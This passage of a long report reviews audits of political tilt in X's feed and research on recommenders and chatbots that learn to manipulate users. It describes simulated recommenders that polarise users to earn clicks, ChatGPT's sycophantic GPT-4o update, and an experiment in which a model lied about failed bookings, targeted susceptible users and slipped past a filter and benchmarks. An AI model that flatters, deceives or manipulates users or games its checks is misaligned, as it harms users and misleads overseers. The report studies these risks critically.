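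Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that accounts on the right probably benefited from how they behaved and from Musk's attention, not from their politics as such. This is plausible, but their figures complicate it. After all the adjustments, accounts on the right no longer had an advantage over neutral accounts, but leaning left still predicted a loss of visibility compared with neutral accounts.

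The analysis also cannot establish causes, because Musk may have noticed accounts that the ranking was already spreading. The measure of agitation is rough too. It relied on the text alone, and one researcher who checked 200 posts agreed only moderately with the model.

Even if the explanation is right, readers' feeds were still tilted. Holding anger constant tests whether the ranking treats equally angry accounts from the left and right alike. This is important for finding out whether an engineer wrote a political rule. For readers, the relevant comparison is between the two feeds as they actually were, and the right gained in that comparison.

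### What new accounts saw during the 2024 election

A year and a half later, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) examined the ranking during a presidential campaign. The team ran a sock-puppet audit, a test with artificial accounts whose behaviour the researchers control. They created 120 accounts and collected over nine million posts from their "For you" feeds between 2 October and 19 November 2024. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and Democratic politicians, 30 followed their counterparts on the right, 30 followed a balanced mixture, and 30 followed nobody, like a newly opened account.

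The accounts that followed nobody best show what X recommends by default. The researchers looked at the 100 people and organisations that X recommended most to these accounts, giving more weight to posts near the top of the feed. Right-leaning ones made up 31% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 21%. Among the top 20, the gap was wider, at 30% to 13%.

Following even a few political accounts quickly changed the recommendations. X showed the left-leaning accounts more voices from the left and fewer from the right, and did the reverse for the right-leaning accounts. If anything, like-minded voices gained slightly more in the left-leaning feeds. The balanced accounts saw a roughly even mix. So the rightward lean in late 2024 appeared where the software had the least information about the user, rather than in every user's feed.

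Two explanations fit this result. Somebody at X might have chosen to favour the right in the default feed. Or the software, with no information about a user, might default to whatever was popular across the platform, which in the weeks around the election might have been posts from the right. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations, because there is no chronological feed of posts from accounts a user does not follow to use as a comparison. The artificial accounts also never liked, clicked or replied, whereas real users would have trained the feed from the first day. Ye and colleagues randomised the accounts' stated interests and ages, but they accept that these settings may still have had some effect on the feed.

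They also suggest that commentators and influencers may have become prominent because X prioritizes paying subscribers. Efstratiou's team had found no visibility advantage for subscribers over unverified accounts in the February 2023 data, but X could have changed how it treated subscribers afterward.

### What the older tilt says about the later one

The results from before 2022 weaken the claim that Musk created the tilt, because a ranked feed on this platform already favoured the right under different owners and engineers. The tilt of 2023 therefore doesn't prove on its own that Musk had political aims.

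But the later tilt may have had a different cause from the earlier one. The company could have kept an inherited tilt for its own reasons, or removed one source of it while adding another. In the months after the purchase, Twitter cut trust and safety staff, and in April 2023 it changed who could have a verified account. The people posting may also have changed.

The two tilts also seem to differ in kind. Huszár's team found that ranking favoured right-leaning news sources over left-leaning ones. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues found that ranking cut the feed share of both conservative and liberal news outlets by more than half. Conservative and liberal activists both gained, but only the conservatives gained new followers. The earlier ranking had benefited elected politicians, among others, whereas Efstratiou and colleagues found that government accounts lost visibility in February 2023.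 They point out that the studies cover different countries and define such accounts differently, so the contrast may be partly an artefact. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that the same unchanged mechanism operated in both periods.

The simplest explanation of the 2023 evidence is that a system built to increase engagement rewarded provocative posts, and accounts on the right wrote more of them. None of these researchers found a rule that favoured posts for being conservative. But they studied the system from outside, and a small deliberate adjustment could have produced similar figures. Musk's own influence is harder to dismiss, because the accounts he replied to were disproportionately on the right and he was by far the most visible person on the platform.

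### The reach of Musk's own posts

In early February 2023, Musk was posting about problems with reach and testing them on his own account. On 9 February he announced work on the recommendation algorithm, and on 13 February he called it the top priority. The next day, users began to remark on how many of his posts they were seeing. The technology newsletter Platformer then alleged that Twitter had deployed code to boost his posts artificially, under the headline "Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first". On 17 February Musk replied that the reports were false and that Twitter was continuing to revise the algorithm. Both sides accept that Twitter changed its ranking in mid-February, but they disagree about whether engineers changed it for Musk in particular.

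Milli and colleagues happened to be collecting feeds at the time, from 11 to 27 February. Musk's posts appeared 151 times among the chronological posts they gathered and 1,387 times among the ranked ones, an increase of 1,236. The next largest increase, for the political commentator Ron Filipkowski, was 144. Musk's posts took up roughly 8% of the places at the top of participants' ranked feeds. In the matched sample from the reanalysis by Efstratiou's team, 94 of the 376 participants had Musk's posts in their chronological feeds and 179 had them in their ranked feeds.

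These figures show that Musk's reach was abnormal but not what caused it. Participants followed his account more than any other. Ranking magnifies small differences in predicted engagement, so an exceptionally popular account might get far more reach than others without special treatment. The counts also cover the whole collection period, so they do not show when his reach rose or fell.

Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, tracked how many views each of Musk's posts received and compared them with views of posts by Joe Biden, then US president. From 13 to 16 February, Musk's views rose to about four standard deviations above their level in the first week of the month, while Biden's showed no such rise.

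They then divided the likes on each post by its views. The share of viewers who liked Musk's posts did not rise, though it should have if the ranking had spread them because they were unusually appealing that week. Replies and other reactions also increased in total because more people saw the posts, but the chance that any one viewer would react stayed the same.

This makes popularity a poor explanation for the jump, and its suddenness suggests a change in the software. That change may not have singled out Musk's account. A general adjustment could have favored accounts that share some of its characteristics, such as an enormous number of followers, and a comparison with Biden alone might not reveal that. No other account in Milli's data gained even an eighth as much, which makes a general adjustment less likely. The claim that engineers wrote a rule specifically for Musk still depends on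 Platformer's reporting, which these measurements support but Musk denies.

If that reporting is correct, the extra reach was intended, but the evidence that it affected opinion is thin. Gravino and colleagues counted how often posts about Musk on other platforms used words from his recent tweets. Compared with the preceding week, these words became about 70% more frequent on Instagram and 62% more frequent on Facebook, while a 10% rise on Reddit could have been chance. This suggests that the boost helped him set the subject of conversation. But journalists were also writing about the alleged boost during those days, which would have spread his words anyway.

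An owner who forces his posts on users can lose goodwill even as he gains attention. After Musk did this, a hashtag calling on users to block him became the top trend on Twitter on 15 February, and its use rose more than tenfold.

In a 2024 working paper, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic claimed that another break occurred in July of that year, during the presidential campaign. The timing is suggestive because Musk endorsed Trump that month, but this is also the main weakness of the claim. An endorsement by the platform's owner would draw attention to him and the side he had joined even if nobody changed the ranking. Reach and engagement figures can identify the week in which something changed, but on their own they can't show whether the cause was the software or users' interests. The February 2023 episode is better documented because both sides agree that engineers were altering the algorithm,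 and researchers have comparable feeds from the same weeks.

### What the published code reveals

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, about six weeks after the jump in Musk's view counts. Efstratiou's team considers it highly likely that the February feeds came from the same version or a very similar one. But Twitter could have added a temporary rule and removed it before publishing the code, so the absence of such a rule from the published version would not prove that Twitter never used one.

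The code did contain labels that marked whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican, and whether Musk had written a post. Efstratiou and colleagues think engineers probably used them for testing and monitoring. The labels do not by themselves raise or lower a post's score, but engineers who used them to compare versions of the ranking could have seen whether a new version helped one party or Musk. The code cannot show whether anyone checked for a tilt, but if they did and found one, whoever approved that version accepted it knowingly.

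The release also showed that a simple statistical model discards the weaker candidate posts before the neural network predicts reactions. The network bases its predictions on several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement.

The scoring formula doesn't refer to politics, and a reply gets the same weight whether a socialist or a conservative wrote the post. If the tilt arises from engagement, it enters earlier, through the predictions, so reading the formula would not reveal it. Someone would need to run the trained system on real users' data and compare the results for posts from left and right. Li and Gao had to build their simulation without X's internal records.

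X published its recommender again in January 2026. It uses a newer kind of neural network to make predictions but adds up weighted reactions in the same way as before. The weights X added in August show that a reply now counts for less, but not why X made the change or how its staff expected it to affect political posts. X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict rule-breaking, so outsiders cannot check whether those systems treat posts from the left and the right alike.

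## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

The formula that X published scores each post separately by adding up the predicted reactions to it, with no term for how the post might affect what the user clicks next month. Engineers can also train a recommender by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its choices to increase the total reward over many steps. If the reward is engagement, training can credit a post for much later clicks, including clicks that happen only because the post changed the user's interests.

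Large platforms already use reinforcement learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) note in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that Facebook has begun to build it into its systems. Researchers have mostly used simulations to study whether reinforcement learning leads software to change people when nobody designed it to, because this is hard to study on a live platform.

### How changing a user can pay

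In a hypothetical example, a neutral user clicks calm items with probability 0.5 and angry items with probability 0.4. After seeing one angry item, the user clicks angry items with probability 0.8. A recommender shows this user three items and receives one point per click.

Three calm items yield 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 expected clicks, and three angry items yield 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.0. A system that maximises the sum therefore shows an angry item first. It loses 0.1 expected clicks at the first step and gains 0.3 at each of the next two. A system that maximises only the next step's expected clicks compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows a calm item. This leaves the user neutral, so the system makes the same choice at every step.

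Engineers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a click one step away by a factor γ and a click two steps away by γ². In this example, the angry sequence earns more total reward whenever γ is above about 0.26, so even a system that gives later clicks little weight would change the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans set γ to 0.999 in their simulation.

The reward here counts only clicks. The software only has to learn that users click more when their history begins with an angry item, which requires no concept of anger or opinion. If the designers never notice, the change in the user is an emergent effect.

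### Causal influence diagrams

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a way to find such incentives before anyone trains a system. They use causal influence diagrams, whose arrows show how a system's decisions affect the world and the reward. In their recommender example, the system chooses posts and is rewarded for clicks. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, since people respond to what they see. Another runs from posts to the user's opinion, and a third from opinion to clicks.

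Because a path runs from posts to clicks through the user's opinion, the recommender has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on that opinion. To isolate this path, they hold the post fixed and change only the opinion, setting it to what it would have been after a different post. In the three-item example, the user clicks an angry second item with probability 0.4 if the first item was calm and 0.8 if the first was angry. The second item is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the change in the user.

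A path shows that influencing users could affect the reward, but not that it would increase the reward. If angry items put people off clicking altogether, the path would still exist, but a system that maximised clicks would avoid those items. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore say that a system has an instrumental goal of influencing its users only if such a path exists and some change in the users would raise the system's expected reward.

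The diagram includes the user's interests even though the software never records them. The paper explains why with an example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The software has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click a later article on federal politics. Without these hidden interests, the diagram would omit one cause of the clicks and the path that makes manipulation possible.

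Kasirzadeh and Evans call this kind of manipulation user tampering. User tampering is "learnable" if the system has an instrumental goal of affecting the user's interests. A system "exploits" it if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect interests. The click-summing system in the three-item example exploits user tampering in this sense, because the same training would lead it to show only calm items if the user's probabilities stayed at 0.5 and 0.4.

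### User tampering in a political feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a standard algorithm would exploit this possibility. Their simulated recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It received one point per click, and its only inputs were how many articles it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked.

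The five simulated users ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strong left user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the other two types. The researchers also built in a rule for polarisation. Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing article, their chance of clicking left-wing articles was multiplied by a random factor averaging more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75%. The same rule applied in reverse to right-wing users, and centrists did not change.

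The recommender learned through Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. The experiment used a simple version because it provably converges on the best policy for the problem, whereas the neural-network versions used in industry might settle on a harmless policy even when tampering would earn more reward.

With left-wing users, the trained system showed mostly left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed what kind of users they were. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. It then switched to left-wing articles for the second half, when users had become more likely to click them. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they already liked. The pattern also appeared with four kinds of user not included in the training.

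Suppose, using invented numbers, that each right-wing article multiplies the strong left user's probability of clicking a left-wing one by 1.1. Seven right-wing articles then raise that probability from 40% to the 75% ceiling. The user has a 10% chance of clicking each right-wing article, compared with the original 40% for a left-wing one, so the recommender loses 0.3 expected clicks per article, or 2.1 in total. Every left-wing article after that gains an extra 0.35 expected clicks, which makes up the loss after six articles.

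Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote a cruder recommender that chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned about as many clicks. They take this as a sign that tampering was not necessary for good results, even though repeated training kept producing it. The comparison is imperfect because ten random choices include about three articles from the opposing side, so the crude recommender accidentally polarised its users a little and benefited from it.

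To prevent tampering, a designer could hide users' click histories from the software, but then it could hardly learn what they like. Another proposal is to model each user's original preferences and reward the system for the clicks this model predicts instead of real clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the model would go out of date. Someone who became interested in politics for their own reasons would still be shown very little of it. *Discovering Agents* (2022) questions whether a redesign that earlier researchers had judged safe removes the problem. Under one plausible interpretation, the redesigned system would still adapt its recommendations if people began to respond differently to its influence.

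### How choosing among training runs brings back long-term effects

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines how a seemingly easier remedy, training a system to count only the next click, can fail. The paper distinguishes an incentive that is present from one that is also revealed, meaning that the system would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training. This training hides the incentive to change users but doesn't remove it, and a later change to the training procedure can reveal it.

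Researchers demonstrated this with a small game in which a learner repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers trained learners to count only the current round, so the correct behaviour was to defect, and any regular cooperation meant that long-term effects had somehow influenced the training.

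Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique for tuning machine learning systems. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, many learners cooperated, even though the reward was the same and each learner's own training still ignored the future.

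Selection explains much of this. A learner that happens to cooperate faces better conditions in the next round, so it scores well when the learners are compared and gets copied. The same could happen in the three-item example. Suppose engineers run many copies of the one-step recommender with some randomness in each, and one copy happens to show angry items early. By the time the engineers compare the copies, that copy's users are clicking 80% of the items it shows, while users of the other copies are clicking 50%. The engineers keep the copy with the most clicks, along with whatever made it more likely to show angry items.

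A company that repeatedly retrains and tunes its feed may also select for versions that change users, even if its engineers rejected long-horizon training because they worried about manipulation. The effect would be stronger if each trial lasted long enough for the changes in users to affect its results.

Krueger and colleagues found that cooperation appeared even when they compared learners after every round, which left no time for cooperating to bring a later reward within the same interval. They suspect this happens because a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with the high rewards that earlier cooperation produced. To check, they trained Q-learning without selection among learners and with the discount factor γ set to zero, which gives future rewards no weight. In three of five runs, it still cooperated 80–90% of the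 time. Setting γ to zero therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

They also simulated a news recommender that tried to predict which type of article each user would click, and put an article of that type at the top of the page. By assumption, users became more interested in the topic of that article, and users who liked the top article came back more often. The software was rewarded for accuracy, so it could do better either by predicting well or by ending up with more predictable users.

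With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster. Users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. In most runs, a single type of user came to dominate within a few hundred steps. At the same level of accuracy, however, population-based training caused more change only when accuracy was above about 60%. Below that it caused less, which suggests that only fairly capable systems could make use of the incentive to change users.

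Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through different copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier investment. It reduced cooperation to near-normal levels in most versions of the game but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

A company could also estimate how a recommender would change people before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model infers how users' preferences have moved, then simulates how they would move under a new recommender. People's tastes change anyway, so the predicted preferences need a baseline. The researchers compared them with the user's initial preferences and with the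 preferences the same user would develop under a feed of random items. They call the second baseline "natural".

The method was tested on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, all starting near the same point. Users in some regions of the circle chose more consistently, which produced more engagement, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those regions. Users also adapted their preferences to what they expected to see in the future.

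The table shows each recommender's engagement, measured first by the preferences users ended up with and then by the two reference points. Low numbers in the last two rows mean that users engaged with things they would not otherwise have wanted.

| Engagement judged by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
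| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by an ordinary measure, so a platform that monitored only engagement would have chosen it. But it did worst on the other two measures, moving users far from where they had started and gathering them in one region of the circle.

The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, though less far. It could do this without planning, because each recommendation changes the user slightly and the best immediate response to the changed user may push them further. The same can happen in the three-item example. If the one-step system shows a single angry item while trying out unfamiliar content, it then compares 0.8 with 0.5 and shows angry items from that point on. Short-sighted training removes the incentive to change people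 but not the influence, so designers who switch to it may still get an unintended feedback loop.

Training rewarded the penalised systems for engagement on all three measures. For the long-horizon system, this largely prevented the shift, but engagement at the time fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which was below the ordinary short-sighted system. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising may disagree.

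These results assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. When Carroll and colleagues used their trained model instead, its estimates still ranked the penalised long-horizon system above the unpenalised one. However, the model overestimated the unpenalised system's total across the three measures, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

Deciding which changes to penalise is harder. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a random feed is a poor standard because people welcome some changes a recommender causes. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A feed that brought this about would help him, yet a penalty based on his initial tastes would discourage it. They conclude that a system has to learn which preferences people want to have. They also recognise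 that this solution could fail, since a recommender might change those higher-level preferences first and then satisfy them.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their reference points would penalise some harmless systems. They chose the random feed as a substitute for how a person's tastes would develop with full access to all content and unlimited ability to process it, which nobody can observe. Random feeds are not neutral, because if most of the posts on a platform are angry, a random selection will be mostly angry too.

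### When the designer rewards the change

Sparr (2022), in the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, told the software to alter users' politics, which nobody did in the other simulations. Each simulated user had a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right) and saw up to 500 items from seven categories, ranging from far left to far right. Users moved towards content slightly different from their own views and away from very different content. They preferred to click on items close to their views, and they might leave the platform if they saw too many items they didn't want.

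Sparr trained one recommender to earn a point for any click. A second earned points only for clicks on far-left or far-right items, and a third only for clicks on items near the centre.

| Rewarded clicks | Share of items clicked | Users who left | Where users' views gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any item | 60% | 15% | Near −0.5 and 0.25 |
| Far left and far right only | 59% | 18% | Near −0.8 and 0.8 |
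| Near the centre only | 51% | 23% | Near −0.25 and 0.25, with a few at 0 |

The first two systems have almost the same click rates and lose similar numbers of users, but they end up with very different user populations. A manager, advertiser or regulator who saw only the usual business figures would have little reason to suspect that the second system's owner had set it to radicalise people.

A survey of users' opinions would show the difference between these two systems, but not what anyone intended. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained also polarised its users, although its reward counted only clicks. Suppose, in the three-item example, that an owner wants angry users and rewards the software only for clicks on angry items. It will show three angry items, just as the click-summing system did. An outsider who watched both feeds and interviewed both users would find no difference.

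The two systems would behave differently if the user could not be changed. If the probability of clicking an angry item stayed at 0.4, the click-summing system would switch to calm items, because they would earn 1.5 clicks and angry items only 1.2. The owner's system would keep showing angry items. This is easy to test in a simulation. Outsiders can't prevent real people from being influenced. They could create artificial accounts with fixed responses, but a system trained on millions of changeable users might treat those accounts like everyone else's.

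The reward in Sparr's polarising system refers to the far left and far right, so someone inside the company could see the aim by reading it. But an owner who had read the research on user tampering could choose an ordinary click reward with a long horizon, expecting it to polarise people. The effect would then be intended even though nothing in the code mentioned politics.

### From simulated users to real platforms

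Both political simulations simplified the task by sorting content into political categories in advance. Real posts usually carry no such labels, but Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, found that a recommender can learn users' political positions without them. They trained a basic recommender on records of what nearly 40,000 X users had shared. To predict sharing, the model arranged users in an abstract space, and this arrangement came to reflect their positions from left to right, independently of age and gender. The researchers then altered these political representations and examined how the recommendations changed in leaning, diversity and relevance.

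Software can therefore learn people's politics as a by-product of predicting what they will share, much as Netflix's software could approximate racial categories from viewing habits. That provides the first stage of the strategy in the tampering simulation, profiling users, but not the second, changing their politics. Faverjon and colleagues used real sharing data but generated the recommendations themselves.

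Whether tampering would increase a recommender's reward on a real platform depends on how people change, and every simulation here assumes an answer. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarisation rule on a study by Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018), which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. Sparr cites a later experiment on Facebook in which exposure to opposing news outlets reduced hostility between the two sides. The studies measured different things, so both may be right. But if users became more moderate when they saw opposing views, a recommender would gain nothing from the strategy that Kasirzadeh and Evans observed.

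Sparr's click-only system shows how much the results depend on assumptions about users. Its reward was essentially the same as theirs, but his users could be attracted as well as repelled. The system recommended almost no extreme content, and fewer users held extreme views at the end than at the start, although the gap between the two main groups had grown.

Carroll and colleagues say that they set up their environment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may not have this property. Real users also change slowly and for many reasons unrelated to their feed. The experiment on X did move opinions, but the average shift after seven weeks of use was small. The effect of any single post must be tiny, and a learning algorithm would have to detect it among all the other influences on what someone clicks. More data and better models make this easier, so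 the obstacle may be temporary.

These simulations are good evidence that a click reward can lead software to change people without anyone intending it, but poor evidence of how often this happens. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The X experiment measured a ranked feed's effect on opinion, but it could not show whether the software had learned to favour certain posts because of their effect on later engagement. Testing for that would require control over the system's training, or at least access to its training records. In their later paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues point out that outsiders can seldom study a deployed recommender properly without its owner's permission, which owners rarely give because the findings might damage their reputation.

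## Chatbots trained on user approval

Chatbot companies can collect user feedback much like the clicks that recommender systems use. OpenAI's ChatGPT lets people rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the company can use those ratings in training. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed what they said, then withdrew it within days.

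Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) say sycophantic chatbots tend to agree with users, flatter them and avoid challenging their views, even when criticism would be more useful. The effect on opinion could be hard to detect. A sycophantic chatbot might tell both a supporter and an opponent of gun control that they are right, and make both more certain. The average opinion would not change, so a study looking for a tilt like the one on X would miss the effect.

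### How approval becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published principles for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts, much as Facebook decided how many points a comment earned.

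Suppose a user writes that a carbon tax would wreck the economy and asks whether ChatGPT agrees. In this invented case, a balanced answer scores 0.8 for quality and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while an answer that simply agrees scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. The total score is quality plus the chance of a thumbs-up multiplied by a weight. The balanced answer scores higher (0.90 to 0.78) if the weight is 0.2, but agreement scores higher (1.5 to 1.3) if the weight is 1. The same calculation applies to a user who loves the tax, so at the higher weight training would favour agreeing with both users, although nobody wrote a rule about agreement.

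People seem to reward agreement. Naveed and Fain cite earlier research in which human ratings sometimes favoured answers that matched the user's view even when they were no more truthful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues add that users often rate an answer before its consequences appear, and can't see everything the chatbot did. They also say it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the pre-training data.

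Developers have long trained models on ratings from paid annotators. Ratings from users are free, and a company that wants users to come back has reason to please them. But training on user ratings carries the risk that a model will learn what pleases each kind of user, because users reveal their views and circumstances as they talk. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn what pleases annotators in general.

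### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, that it had wanted its update to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective" across a variety of tasks. In a longer account on 2 May, it added that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

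Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company does not say what that signal measured. It thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift and memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

By this account the effect was emergent at the training stage, because nobody aimed at flattery or predicted that the combination would produce it. But the general risk was already known. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Williams and his co-authors had published their warning about training on user ratings about five months earlier. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.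 The effect was therefore foreseeable, though this doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI foresaw it.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of behaviour showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. They therefore partly measure the same approval that the model had just been trained to win, so a more flattering model should be expected to pass. OpenAI had research projects on mirroring and emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

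Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Managers had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few testers' impressions. They launched it, and OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

This was the step at which people knowingly accepted a risk, but the risk was vague because the testers had not identified the problem. On the published evidence, the sycophancy was still unforeseen on the day of release. Facebook's researchers, by contrast, had identified the problem with its ranking by April 2019.

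OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote that the withdrawn model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

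OpenAI removed the extra sycophancy once it understood the effect, so it never became a side effect that the company knew about and kept. That conclusion doesn't extend to the restored version, because OpenAI described it as "more balanced", not as free of sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy before the update.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and there is no equivalent of the documents that Frances Haugen took from Facebook. The company admits overruling its own testers, which makes its sequence of events more believable, but it also has a reason to describe a mistake in balancing signals rather than a pursuit of popularity. Neither account includes an ablation, in which engineers would retrain the model without the thumbs ratings and measure the difference. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report measuring whether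 the update changed anyone's opinions.

### How a model learned to single out susceptible users

Williams and colleagues tested the effects of training on user ratings in more detail. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers retrained the model to imitate the highest-rated conversations and avoid responses like those in the lowest-rated ones.

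The simulated users discussed personal problems, tried to book tickets, asked whether they should do something harmful, or asked political questions. In the political conversations, the model inferred the user's opinion from the question. It often agreed with users before this training, and afterwards it agreed strongly with the most extreme views. In the booking conversations, a software tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

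At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the conversations about personal problems more realistic by having as few as 2% of users approve of encouragement to do something harmful. The trained model encouraged those users and gave the rest sensible advice.

Such a small minority is enough because a model gains approval by treating those users differently. If 20 of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and the other 980 approve only of honest advice, a model gets 980 thumbs-up by giving everyone honest advice and 20 by encouraging everyone. It gets all 1,000 if it can tell the users apart and respond accordingly. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model to tell them apart, provided the conversation contains some clue. In most of the simulations, the clue was a background note implying that the user was gullible or too dependent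 on the chatbot, but the result also held when the notes did not imply this.

Williams and colleagues tested the 2% minority only in conversations about personal problems. A model might learn in the same way to endorse conspiracy theories for the few people who want that and correct them for everyone else, but they did not test this.

The researchers tried two remedies, and neither reliably prevented the harmful behaviour. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this barely reduced the behaviour. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly. This helped in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather,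 which the filter was worse at catching. Even where the filter recognised most of the harm, the model could learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

The manipulative models also often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. The safety examples improved the scores even of models that still encouraged harm, so a developer relying on benchmarks would have thought the remedy had worked.

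The researchers also had the trained models write out their reasoning before answering. The models nearly always justified a harmful answer as good for the user, and some of the reasoning described deceiving users for their own benefit. This looks like intent, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The experiment's main weakness is that all its users were simulated. The researchers told them what to reward, so the results cannot show how many real users rate answers this way. This is less serious because the effect needs only a small minority of such users. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned the behaviour. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others from about the same time, in which training on ratings from real people led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions.

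The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the chatbots mostly learned to win approval from users without changing them first, whereas the simulated recommenders benefited from doing so. When Williams and colleagues tried rewarding approval over as many as ten steps, training became so unstable that the harm did not increase.

### Whether agreement changes opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people, on how sycophantic chatbots affect political attitudes. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans briefly discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their views, some to one instructed to question them, and some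 to one with no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot told to validate users' views raised the extremity of their attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04 points. A chatbot told to question users' views lowered extremity by 2.28 points. These changes are small, but they came from one short conversation. GPT-4 without either instruction did not significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers. The finding therefore applies to chatbots told to agree, and does not show that the product most people use has the same effect.

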